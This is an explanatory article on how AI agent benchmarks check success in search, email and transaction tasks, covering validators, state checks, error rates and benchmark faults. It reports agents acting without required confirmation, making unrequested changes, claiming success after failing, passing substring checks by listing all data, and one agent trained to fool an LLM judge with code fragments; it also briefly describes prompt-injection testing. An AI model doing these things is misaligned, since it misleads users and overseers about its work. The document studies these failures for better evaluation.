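# Grading AI agents on mixed tasks: how success is checked in search, email and transactions

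## What does it mean to say that an agent succeeded?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a mail program, over several steps. People use agents to look things up, send messages, fill in forms, and buy or cancel things. Researchers compare agents by running them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether the agent did each one. They usually report a single number, the success rate. For example, *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 completed 98% of 690 simulated office tasks, compared with 43% for the best agent of 2024. The success rate depends on the procedure as well as the agent, and deciding whether an agent succeeded is a large part of the difficulty of evaluating it.

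### Three tasks and the evidence they leave

Consider three requests that a person might make:

- Report the cheapest direct flight on a given date.
- Email a colleague the corrected invoice.
- Cancel an order and refund it to the original card.

Each request comes with an environment, which is the set of real or simulated websites, mailboxes, databases or files on which the agent acts. For the flight, these are travel sites; for the invoice, a mailbox and a folder that holds both the old file and the corrected one; and for the order, a shop's order and payment records. Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the full record of actions, tool results, screens and messages. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as a sequence (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T), where each a is an action such as a click and each s is a screenshot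 of what the agent could see at that point.

The validator is the procedure that decides whether a run counts as a success. It can be code, a person, or a language model (called an LLM judge). Its verdict can depend on what it examines. Rosset and colleagues define their validator as a function of the user's goal and the trajectory, whereas a state check inspects the environment after the run, such as the rows of a database. The trajectory may not match the state of the environment. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its run with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

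Cancelling the order changes a record, so code can do most of the checking. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline for tasks of this kind. When a conversation between agent and customer ends, code compares the final database with the one end state that annotators marked as correct. If the customer also asked for information, the code searches the agent's messages for it.

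The flight search produces only a sentence, so a state check has nothing to inspect. Styles and Miller name this as a limit of their method, which cannot grade a pure question that leaves the environment unchanged. Whoever grades the sentence needs to know the lowest direct fare independently, and that fare can change over time.

The invoice falls between these cases. Code can compare the recipient and the attachment with the correct ones. The body is free text, and dozens of wordings would be acceptable, but a message that quotes the old total would fail even if it attached the right file.

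### Outcome, process and side effects

A single success rate combines whether the user got what they asked for, whether the agent acted properly along the way, and whether it changed anything else.

Whether an agent succeeded can depend on how success is defined, as this invented example shows. A customer asks an agent to cancel an order and refund the original card. The shop's rules require the agent to list the details and get a "yes" before it cancels anything. The agent skips that step, cancels the right order and refunds the right card. It then overwrites the customer's default delivery address. The customer got the requested cancellation and refund, but the agent broke a rule and made a change that nobody requested.

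A validator that checks only the order and the refund would pass this run, but one that compares the whole database with the goal state would fail it because of the address. If the agent had left the address alone, the second validator would pass it too, because the database doesn't record whether the customer said "yes". Yao and colleagues acknowledge that full marks under their own scoring may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, because an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

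*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) graded outcome and process separately on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one example, two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised payment, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. A customer who isn't told may well fail to send it. Across seven models and 840 runs, 69.3% passed the outcome check and only 13.8% passed both checks. Four out of five runs that passed the outcome check had therefore broken at least one of the benchmark's process rules.

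In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating so that they can check what the agent told the user against what it had read and done. Across three models on τ-bench, they classed 27% to 78% of the reported successes as "corrupt", meaning that the completed task concealed a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) puts the share at 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on τ-bench's successor.

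These figures are large partly because of how the evaluators wrote and applied the rules. In CXBench, a single failed finding, however minor, is enough to fail the process verdict, and Yu and colleagues say that their verdicts are not findings of legal non-compliance. *Willful Disobedience* counts it as a violation to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which need not affect the result. An unconfirmed cancellation is more serious. A process score therefore means little to someone who hasn't read the rules behind it. The studies do establish that checking the final state cannot replace checking the agent's conduct.

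A run can also pass on process but fail on outcome. Suppose an agent finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password. Rosset and colleagues give such a run full process credit but fail it on outcome, since the user still has nothing. When they tested a GPT-5-based agent on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, 63.5% of runs passed on process and 39.9% on outcome. Live websites block agents in ways that a simulated shop does not, which probably explains much of the contrast with CXBench.

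Side effects, meaning changes that the user did not ask for, need to be counted separately. Rosset and colleagues check the trajectory for them in a separate pass, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do unasked. Their example is an agent that buys a warranty along with the product. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), the original version of the office benchmark, uses a simpler method and counts any change to the databases that does not exactly match the correct end state as a side effect. That definition also counts botched attempts at the right change, such as an email to the wrong person.

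On this measure, the rate of side effects fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Claude Fable 5 failed about 2.3% of the tasks, so roughly four in five of its failures left a wrong change behind, compared with fewer than half for GPT-4. Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents "now fail almost entirely in harmless ways" therefore seems inconsistent with their own figures. Failures have become much rarer, but a larger share of them do some damage, which the completion rate alone would not show.

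### Two ways for a score to mislead

Even a benchmark that checks only the outcome can go wrong in two ways. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, names the two conditions a benchmark must meet to avoid them.

Outcome validity holds when the validator reports success if and only if the task was done. Suppose the validator for the invoice task checks for a message to the colleague with an attachment whose name contains "invoice". An agent that attaches the old, uncorrected file would pass without having done the task. Outcome validity also fails if the agent sends a link to the corrected file and the colleague opens it, but the validator reports a failure because it found no attachment.

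A task is valid if an agent can complete it if and only if the agent has the ability the task is meant to test. Suppose the travel site in the flight task shows only direct flights, cheapest first. An agent that ignores the words "cheapest" and "direct" and reads out the top line will give the right answer. The validator correctly accepts that answer, but the result doesn't show whether the agent can compare fares. The task is also invalid if the site's date picker is broken, because then even an agent that can compare fares couldn't find the right one.

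In the slides for a talk, Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, sets the conditions out as two equivalences, which join into a chain:

ability ⟺ successful outcome ⟺ positive verdict

Task validity is the left-hand link and outcome validity the right-hand one. A verdict is evidence of ability only if both hold.

Simple errors in a benchmark can cause it to fail an agent that did the task correctly. In the 2024 version of WorkBench, some instructions always used "more than" although the answer key sometimes assumed "less than", so an agent that followed the instruction correctly was marked as failing. Styles and Miller fixed this and several similar faults, and the same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one.

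Some grading problems have no simple fix. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, but the user got a better solution. An airline might agree that the run failed. Evaluators have to decide what counts as success, and for whom, before they can check whether a validator detects it.

### Counting a validator's mistakes

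To measure outcome validity one needs a set of runs whose true outcome is known, usually because people have examined them with care. Take 100 invented runs of the order task:

| | Validator says success | Validator says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Task not done | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 failed runs that the validator counts as successes are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of all failed runs, 12 out of 60, or 20%. The 4 successful runs that it counts as failures are false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of all successful runs, 4 out of 40, or 10%. Because there are more false positives than false negatives, the benchmark would report a success rate of 48% for an agent whose true rate is 40%.

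Of the 48 runs that the validator declared successful, 12 (25%) were not. This figure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate of 20%, which has a different denominator. CXBench's "false-pass" refers to a different problem, in which the outcome check correctly assessed the outcome but the process was faulty.

Validator and truth agree on 84 of the 100 runs. That sounds respectable until one notices that a validator which always said "failure" would agree on 60. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that chance alone would produce. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, it is

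$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the table, 40% of runs are true successes, and the validator marks 48% of runs as successes. If it assigned its verdicts at random at that rate, it would be correct on 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.192 of runs as successes and 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.312 as failures, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.504. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The validator that marks every run as a failure has a kappa of 0.

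Kappa depends on the mix of successful and failed runs as well as on the validator. If the same validator, with the same two error rates, grades an agent that truly succeeds 90 times in 100, raw agreement rises to 89% and kappa drops to about 0.53. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review from a field with long experience of the problem, warns that kappa values cannot be reliably compared across studies.

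Kappa also doesn't show whether a validator is more likely to pass failed runs or reject successful ones. On 140 runs with human labels for outcome, Rosset and colleagues' validator reached a kappa of 0.64, close to the invented validator's 0.68. It passed only 1% of the failed runs (its false positive rate) but rejected 32% of the successful ones (its false negative rate). The invented validator errs in the opposite direction, counting too many failures as successes. Anyone choosing between the two would want both error rates. The human labels are uncertain too. When two annotators judged the same runs in a second set of 106, their verdicts on outcome agreed with a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57.

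### The contrast with a multiple-choice test

A multiple-choice test such as MMLU, which Zhu and colleagues use as their point of comparison, needs very little of this apparatus. The examiner writes one answer key, and the same line of code checks the chosen letter against it for every question, whether in law or chemistry. The letter is the only evidence the examiner has, because the model has no environment to alter and its conduct is not graded unless the examiner also marks the working. The questions about process and side effects therefore do not arise.

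Multiple-choice tests also have faults. The answer key can be wrong, and a model can guess, but blind guessing among four options is known in advance to earn about 25%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty of agent tasks to the need to set up an environment and interpret unstructured results. Grading the flight task requires a trustworthy record of fares, grading the invoice task requires someone or something to read the message, and grading the refund task requires access to the shop's financial records. The examiner must also find out, separately for each task, how often an agent could pass without the relevant ability.

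## How are search tasks graded?

A search task leaves only an answer to inspect, so its validator compares that answer with a reference answer, or answer key. Zhu and colleagues describe three common ways to do this. Whole-string matching requires the agent's answer to match the key character for character. Substring matching only requires the key to appear somewhere in the answer. An LLM judge decides whether the answer and the key agree.

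### Five answers to the flight question

Suppose the cheapest direct flight on the chosen date costs £187.40, and the evaluator has stored "£187.40" as the key. The table shows how each validator would grade five invented answers.

| Agent's answer | Should it pass? | Whole string | Substring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "£187.40" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reformatted: "187.40 GBP" | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
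| Rounded: "About £187" | Depends on the user | Fail | Fail | Depends on its instructions |
| Negated: "Not £187.40" | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| List: every price from £150.00 to £250.00 | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The verdicts in the two string columns follow from the definitions. The last column shows the verdicts expected from a competent judge with sensible instructions, and a real judge can give different ones.

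Whole-string matching produces no false positives here, but it rejects a correct fare if the agent writes "GBP" or answers in a sentence, such as "The cheapest direct flight costs £187.40". Evaluators can reduce this problem by telling the agent what format to use. Zhu and colleagues then count ignoring the format as a real failure, which seems fair as long as the task stated the format.

Substring matching accepts the full sentence, but it also accepts the negated answer and the list of 10,001 prices. Shortening the key to "187.40" would let the GBP answer pass, but it would also let "$187.40" and "£1,187.40" pass.

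An agent can sometimes pass a τ-bench task by listing everything, because the information that the benchmark checks for in the agent's messages can be as short as "4". Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that output all the data, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. Most of those passes needed no output, because an agent that did nothing passed 38% and 6.0%. Outputting the data added the other 2 and 3.6 percentage points.

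An LLM judge can in principle handle all five answers, but somebody has to decide whether it should accept the rounded one. A difference of 40 pence matters to someone reconciling an expense claim but not to a traveller choosing between flights. BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, sets the rule in the judge's instructions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the benchmark, uses instructions that follow the original and accept a numerical answer within "a small margin of error", so "about £187" would probably pass.

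Code can also handle much of the reformatting if it first normalises the answer and the key, which means converting them to a common form. "187.40 GBP" and "£187.40" then become the same amount in the same currency. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses normalised checks for nearly all its tasks and an LLM judge for two subjective goals. The checks agreed with the judge 99.87% of the time, cost less, and always return the same verdict. TimeWarp's questions have little ambiguity, though, so the agreement rate may not hold for questions with less clear-cut answers.

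Some evaluators give partial credit instead. *CAFE* (2026) reports F1 scores on BrowseComp-Plus alongside exact matches. In question answering, F1 usually combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, with recall R, the share of the key's words that appear in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the key is "£187.40" and the code splits text at spaces, the wrong answer "Not £187.40" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The correct answer "187.40 GBP" scores 0 because it shares no whole word with the key. Partial credit for shared words is therefore a poor way to grade a fare, even if it works for longer answers.

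### What went wrong in WebArena

WebArena, released in 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. It uses all three kinds of answer check as well as state checks. Its history shows how much these faults matter.

Zhu and colleagues report that faults in WebArena's string matching and LLM judge overstate agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. The introduction to their paper attributes the 5.2% figure to string matching, but it appears to be the upper end for both causes together. They describe one fault in each. Substring matching ignores whatever else the agent wrote, so an agent can pass by adding irrelevant material. The LLM judge accepts an empty reply when the answer key is "N/A", which means the task has no answer.

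The judge also passed a wrong answer to a question about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The key was 63 minutes, but the agent reported a 45-minute walk and an 8-minute drive, which add up to 53. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Daniel Kang uses this case to show that such a judge can fail on a problem as simple as 45 + 8. The agent had not given a total, so the judge needed to add the two numbers before comparing the result with the key. It may have added them wrongly or not added them at all. An evaluator could have avoided the problem by requiring a single number and checking it with code.

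All of these faults inflate scores, but WebArena had others that lowered them. *AgentOccam* (2024), which introduced a web agent, lists answer keys with typing errors, which a fluent agent would correct and so fail an exact match. It also lists answers that failed because they were fuller than the key, and a forum task for which the validator opened the wrong page. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 WebArena tasks and found faults in about 134 of them, 75 in annotation and 59 in grading. One common grading fault was requiring an exact match when the instructions didn't ask for only the answer. Because the faults affect scores in both directions, subtracting five points from an agent's score on the original benchmark does not give its true score.

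Several teams made their own fixes to WebArena's grader. *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced the string matching with five GPT-4.1 judges and took the majority verdict. Voting helps when judges make random mistakes, but five copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, and a majority could still accept an answer of 53 minutes when the correct one is 63. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) kept the string comparisons but fixed how they handled punctuation, number formats and time zones. Each change is reasonable, but as a result, two published WebArena scores may come from different validators.

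*WebArena-Verified*, released separately by the software company ServiceNow, is the most thorough fix. It keeps the original websites but drops both substring matching and the LLM judge. The agent must return its answer in labelled fields for the task type, the status and the data. Code then normalises dates, currencies and other common types. For example, when a task asks for a shop's successful orders in each month from January to May 2023, the agent can write either "Jan" or "January".

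ServiceNow's new release also records the requests the browser sends. The original benchmark passed an agent that reached the right page but never reported the data it was asked for, because the validator checked only the page. The new release fails that run because the agent must both reach the page and declare that it was retrieving data.

*WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 tasks that reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one baseline agent evaluated. The reduction could differ for other agents. Some researchers have switched to the audited version, as in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). A score on the older version still needs a note on which checks produced it.

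### Where did the answer come from?

Even a flawless comparison checks only the answer. An agent can reach the right answer by searching, guessing, or recalling its training data. It can also search, find nothing useful, and cite a page that doesn't support what it wrote. GAIA, BrowseComp and Mind2Web 2 handle these cases differently.

GAIA, a 2023 set of questions for general-purpose assistants, specifies the format of each answer, and code compares the agent's answer with the key. This method relies on answers that are hard to guess, and Zhu and colleagues judged GAIA's answers complex enough to rule out trivial guessing. They found no measures against contamination, the leaking of a benchmark's questions and answers into a model's training data. They also credited GAIA's designers with acknowledging that an agent can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which the grader would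 accept.

BrowseComp also grades only the answer, but with an LLM judge. The judge extracts the final answer from the agent's response, compares it with the answer key, and replies "yes" or "no". Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. This is sensible because a judge relying on its own knowledge might overrule a correct key on an obscure question.

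Because of this precaution, the judge also follows the key when the key is wrong. Chen and colleagues found a BrowseComp question about a book whose author supposedly returned to acting later, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name. The answer to another question was supposed to be the username of a story's author on an internet forum, but the forum credited three usernames and the key listed only one. The judge would fail an agent that gave either of the other two, even though both are correct.

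BrowseComp's judge also records how confident the agent said it was. Evaluators can then compute the calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. This gap matters because a user may act on a confident answer without checking it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with a basic keyword search tool answered 14.6% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 69%. Part of that error may be an artefact, because the judge records 100% whenever the agent states no confidence.

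The number of searches gives some indication of whether an agent looked anything up. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question in its best configuration in 2025 and answered 70.1% correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, averaged 0.94 searches, so it can't have searched on every question, yet it answered 10.4% correctly. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether any of those correct answers came without a search. A simple control would be to ask the same questions with the search tool switched off, since any correct answers would then come from memory or a guess.

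Graders need a separate check to tell whether an agent's sources support its answer. For each question, Chen and colleagues had human annotators label the documents containing the evidence, then measured what share of an agent's citations pointed to those documents. With the better of two search tools, the share was 91.8% for OpenAI's o3, 83.4% for GPT-5 and 58.9% for Claude Opus 4. These averages include questions that the agent got wrong, and an unlabelled page might still support an answer, so they don't show how many correct answers had sources that didn't support them. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than o3, but a smaller share of its citations pointed to the labelled documents, so a higher accuracy score doesn't guarantee a higher citation score.

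BrowseComp-Plus reports citation figures alongside its accuracy score, but they do not affect it. Mind2Web 2, a 2025 benchmark of longer search tasks, makes sources part of the grade. Each task has its own rubric, a set of criteria arranged in a tree, which an LLM judge applies. Some criteria concern whether the answer is correct, and others whether the pages the agent cited support it. An agent that reported the right fare with a link to an irrelevant page would lose marks, whereas GAIA and BrowseComp would pass it. This method requires more judgements by a language model, each of which can be wrong, and somebody has to prepare a rubric for every task.

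None of these graders shows what the agent did between receiving the question and answering it. To check that, an evaluator needs the trajectory. Code can search it for particular page requests, and an LLM judge can read it as a whole.

### When the answer key expires

Because fares change, the answer key to the flight question can go out of date. If the evaluator records the fare on Monday and tests agents on Tuesday, an agent that finds Tuesday's correct fare may fail, while one that reads an old copy of the page may pass. The evaluator can avoid this by looking up the fare when each agent runs, or by testing every agent on a saved copy of the travel site.

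Even facts that don't change can become impossible to find when a website moves or deletes the page that states them. A redesign can also break the validator. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop, checks some results by looking for named elements on live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. As a result, the agent they tested scored 28 percentage points too low. In one case, the site had removed the element that held a search date, so the validator rejected correct actions.

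BrowseComp is exposed to the same changes, because its agents search the live web. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The original benchmark supplied only questions and answers, so Chen and colleagues first had to reconstruct the evidence. They gave o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. They then downloaded the pages, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking them. The researchers lost about a third of the questions on the way:

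| Stage | Questions left | Removed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | | |
| o3 looks for evidence | 1,142 | 124 | Badly formatted output, or the model declined for lack of confidence |
| Download the pages | 1,005 | 137 | At least one web address was invented or resisted downloading |
| Human verification | 830 | 175 | Annotators could not assemble enough evidence, or the question was unsuitable |

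The unsuitable questions included 13 with ambiguous answers, such as the one about usernames. The researchers also removed 42 that required distances from Google Maps, which a fixed set of documents can't supply.

According to Chen and colleagues' figures, at least 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions still had sufficient evidence online in 2025. No more than 34% could therefore have expired, and the true share was probably much lower. Failure to find evidence for the other questions doesn't prove that it had gone. o3 invented some addresses, which never led anywhere, and pages that resist automatic downloading may open normally in a browser. Annotators searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on a question, but the questions were deliberately hard. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) credits BrowseComp-Plus with revealing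 that a substantial portion of the tasks had become unsolvable because of inaccessible or outdated websites, but Chen and colleagues report no such finding, and their figures don't support it.

The stronger argument for a fixed collection is that researchers can test the agent and its search engine separately. When Chen and colleagues replaced the keyword search tool with a better one, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%. On the live web, a reader comparing two products could easily mistake a gap like that for a difference between the models.

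With a fixed set of documents, researchers can also test whether the questions are answerable. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when given all the supporting documents, compared with 14.6% when it had to find them by keyword. Annotators reviewed the remaining 6.5% and confirmed that the documents contained the answers. Most of GPT-4.1's failures therefore came from not finding the evidence, and the ability to find evidence is what a search benchmark should measure.

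The fixed version has weaknesses too. To save money, the search tool returned only about the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, this cut off the answer in every document known to contain it. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents, so the limit had caused some of its earlier failures.

BrowseComp-Plus's collection of 100,195 documents is tiny compared with the web. To test whether size matters, Chen and colleagues added general web pages to bring the total to about 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better search tool but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. They conclude that systems rank in the same order on both collections, but they tested only two weak agents, and a strong agent might respond differently. Later researchers have moved to larger collections.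 *CORE* (2026) uses both BrowseComp-Plus and a version with 553 million web documents, which keeps only the questions for which every step has verified support in the larger collection.

Freezing the documents doesn't prevent models from answering from memory. The longer a fixed set of questions stays public, the more likely its answers are to enter the training data of new models. Evaluators who keep the same questions to avoid outdated answer keys may therefore get scores that depend increasingly on recall, and they would need fresh or private questions to detect this.

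### What a pass establishes

Suppose an agent answers "187.40 GBP", and code converts the currency format and accepts the answer. If the key was current when the agent ran, the user has the right fare. The agent also very probably found the fare somewhere, because a model can't remember a fare that the airline set this morning, and a blind guess among 10,001 equally likely prices would almost never succeed. A correct answer to a BrowseComp question is weaker evidence of a search, because the answer has stayed the same since 2025 and a newer model may have learned it in training. A correct answer is therefore the best evidence of a search when the question's key expires quickly.

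The pass covers only the part of the reply that the validator compared with the answer key. The agent may have given the right fare but the wrong departure time, or linked to a different flight at the same price. If the user needs those details to book, the evaluator has to include them in the key.

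## How are email and messaging tasks graded?

An agent that sends an email leaves a record in the mailbox, and code can check most of it. The body of the email is harder to grade than the answer to a search, because many wordings are correct.

### A validator for the invoice email

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague, Priya, the corrected copy of an invoice and tell her the new total. The old total was £1,450 and the new one is £1,240. The validator needs a copy of the mailbox from before the run to identify what the agent added.

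| Requirement | Rule | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| Sent, not drafted | The message is in the sent folder | Code |
| Right recipient, nobody else | Priya's address is the only one in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields | Code |
| Right attachment | The only attachment has the same contents as the corrected file | Code |
| One copy | The mailbox contains exactly one new outgoing message | Code |
| Says what the user asked | The body gives the new total as £1,240 | Code can find the number, but someone must read the sentence |
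| Says nothing harmful | The body contains no false or private information | A reading of the whole text |

The evaluator has to make decisions even for the rows that code can check. Comparing file names could let the old invoice pass, so the code should compare the files' contents. But if the agent converts the corrected spreadsheet to a PDF, the contents no longer match even though Priya receives the right figures, so the evaluator has to decide whether to allow the conversion. The code must also count every new message, not only those to Priya, or it would miss a separate email to someone else.

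An email passes only if it meets all six requirements, so even rare false rejections add up. If each check wrongly rejected 2% of correct emails, and the mistakes were independent, the validator's false negative rate would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Extra checks usually lower the false positive rate, because a bad email must pass more of them.

### Comparing the whole mailbox with an expected state

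WorkBench grades each run by using code to compare all five of its databases with the expected result. The databases are small and include a mailbox of 500 emails and a calendar of 300 events. The benchmark's 690 tasks come from 69 templates, each with a function that works out the correct changes to the databases. Because the comparison covers every change, there are no separate rules for recipients and copies. A run fails if the agent sends an unwanted message, even one the designers didn't anticipate.

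Some tasks test only whether the agent recognizes that it should do nothing. In one, the user asks it to schedule a catch-up with a colleague if the two haven't met in the last seven days, when they have. The correct outcome for 122 of the 690 tasks is no change, so an agent that never did anything would score 18%. In the 2024 tests by Styles and colleagues, the Mixtral-8x7B model passed 77% of these tasks and 2% of the others, so roughly nine in ten of its passes came from tasks that required no action. This hardly matters for the best agents of 2026, which complete nearly all the tasks, but it can still make a weak agent look more capable than it is.

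The comparison works only if each task has a single correct final state. WorkBench ensures this by giving the agent the exact text to send. In a typical task, the agent must reply to Kofi's latest email with "Got it, thank you!", and code can check for those exact words. The benchmark tests whether an agent can find the right email and address, but not whether it can write a suitable message. It couldn't include the invoice task in its present form because its tool for sending email doesn't accept attachments.

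Checking the recipient was essential in 2024, when GPT-4 often invented addresses such as "fatima@example.com" instead of looking them up. The mistake has almost disappeared. In their 2026 runs, Styles and Miller saw GPT-5.5 make it once and no other model make it at all.

### Writing tests for each task

Evaluators can instead check only the conditions that matter for a particular task. AppWorld, released in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. According to *Position* (2026), it has 750 tasks built from 250 scenarios. It grades them with unit tests, which are short programs that each check one condition. The tests examine changes in the apps' records, including changes the task didn't call for, rather than what the agent says. This let Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, identify failed runs in which the agent had reported success.

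For the invoice, one test might require exactly one new message to Priya, another might require every unrelated record to stay the same, and a third might look for "1,240" in the message body. Tests like these can allow many wordings, but they miss any fault that nobody wrote a test for. Without the third test, an email that quoted the old total would pass.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also has a separate check for each of its 97 tasks, which are set in simulated workspaces, Slack channels, travel sites and banks. Each check is a function that receives the agent's final output and the state of the environment before and after the run, and returns true or false. It can therefore handle a request that needs both an answer and an action, such as counting the day's appointments and emailing the total to someone.

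The benchmark is mainly meant to test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an incoming email. Debenedetti and colleagues combined the 97 tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 test cases. A second function checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The researchers avoided LLM judges because hidden instructions that fool the agent might fool the judge too. Anyone who uses a judge to read an agent's emails faces the same risk, because the agent may quote the attacker's text in a reply.

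When each task has its own checking function, any of those functions can have bugs. *agentdojo inspect*, a modified version of AgentDojo listed in the US government's data catalogue, repairs some of the task suites and drops tasks that its developers considered poor. It also records that the original project has adopted most of the repairs, so two AgentDojo scores may come from different sets of checks.

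A correct grading function can still produce a wrong result if the agent's tools are faulty. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools with their descriptions and found that at least five behaved differently. For instance, the tool for reserving a rental car repeats the end time in its confirmation but doesn't store it. The count depends on how the researchers interpreted each description, and a faulty tool affects scores only in tasks where its fault matters.

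MedAgentBench, which simulates medical records, is a more serious case. When an agent tries to change a record, the software returns the message "accepted and executed successfully", although no code makes the change. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent never sees the disclosure, and the validator uses the message as evidence of success. An email validator that relied on "Email sent successfully" would have the same weakness. Checking the sent folder is safer because it at least shows that the mail tool stored the email.

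### Comparing actions as well as text

A check of the final state can also miss a mistake that the agent covered up. Suppose the agent sends the invoice to the wrong person, deletes that message from the sent folder, and then sends the invoice to Priya. If deleting the message removes its only record, the final mailbox looks right, although in a real office the wrong person would already have the invoice.

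Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, avoid this problem by comparing the agent's actions with a reference set. Gaia2 simulates a phone with 12 apps and has 800 scenarios written by people, plus 320 variants that add noise or put other agents in charge of the apps. The validator ignores actions that only read information, since an agent can search in many ways. It checks the actions that change something in four steps:

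1. Code counts how often the agent used each tool and requires the same counts as in the reference set. A second copy of an email fails here, as would the deletion in the example above.
2. Code pairs each reference action with one of the agent's actions and compares the details that must be exact, such as which email the agent replied to. An LLM judge compares free text, using the user's request as context and guidelines for each tool. The guidelines for emails cover the signature, for example.
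3. Code checks that the agent respected any necessary order. If the user wants a password forwarded to their father once their mother has sent it, the request to the mother must come first.
4. If timing matters, code checks it. When the user wants a follow-up two minutes after an unanswered message, the agent may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

Froger and colleagues tested this validator on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. They also tested an LLM judge that received the agent's actions and all the criteria at once. Both used Llama 3.3 70B. In the table, precision is the share of passed runs that people had labelled as successes, and recall is the share of labelled successes that passed. The false positive rates are calculated from the other columns.

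| Validator | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's validator | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Under 1% |
| LLM judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 | About 33% |

To see where the last column comes from, let s be the share of runs labelled as successes, P the precision and R the recall. The validator wrongly rejects a share s(1 − R) of all runs and wrongly accepts sR(1 − P)/P. These two shares must add up to the disagreement with the labels. For the judge alone,

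$$s\left(0.17 + \frac{0.83 \times 0.47}{0.53}\right) = 0.28$$

which gives s ≈ 0.31. The judge therefore wrongly accepted about 23% of all runs. Since only 69% of the runs were failures, it passed about a third of them. With the model held constant, the improvement must have come from giving code the exact comparisons and asking the judge narrower questions.

These figures may overstate how well the validator serves users. The labels recorded the verdict the validator was expected to give, and its rules reject some harmless choices. If the reference action uses the Chats app, an agent that sends the same message through the Messages app fails. A user who didn't mind which app the agent used would call that a false negative, but the test may not count it as an error. An extra message such as "thanks, I'll send it shortly" would also fail the run, because the agent would have sent more messages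 than the reference solution.

The judge remains the easiest part to exploit. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent using an early version of the validator as the reward, the agent learned to fill its final message to the user with complicated fragments of code. The judge passed these messages even though they contained no useful answer. The attack worked on search tasks, where the message was the agent's only graded action. Adding a check on the message's style stopped it.

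### Exchanges that take several emails

In a negotiation, the right second email depends on the reply to the first. Gaia2 divides scenarios like this into turns and grades each one separately. When the validator runs alongside the agent, it starts the next turn only if the last one was correct. This prevents a simulated contact from replying to a request the agent never sent, but an agent that recovers from an early mistake gets no credit.

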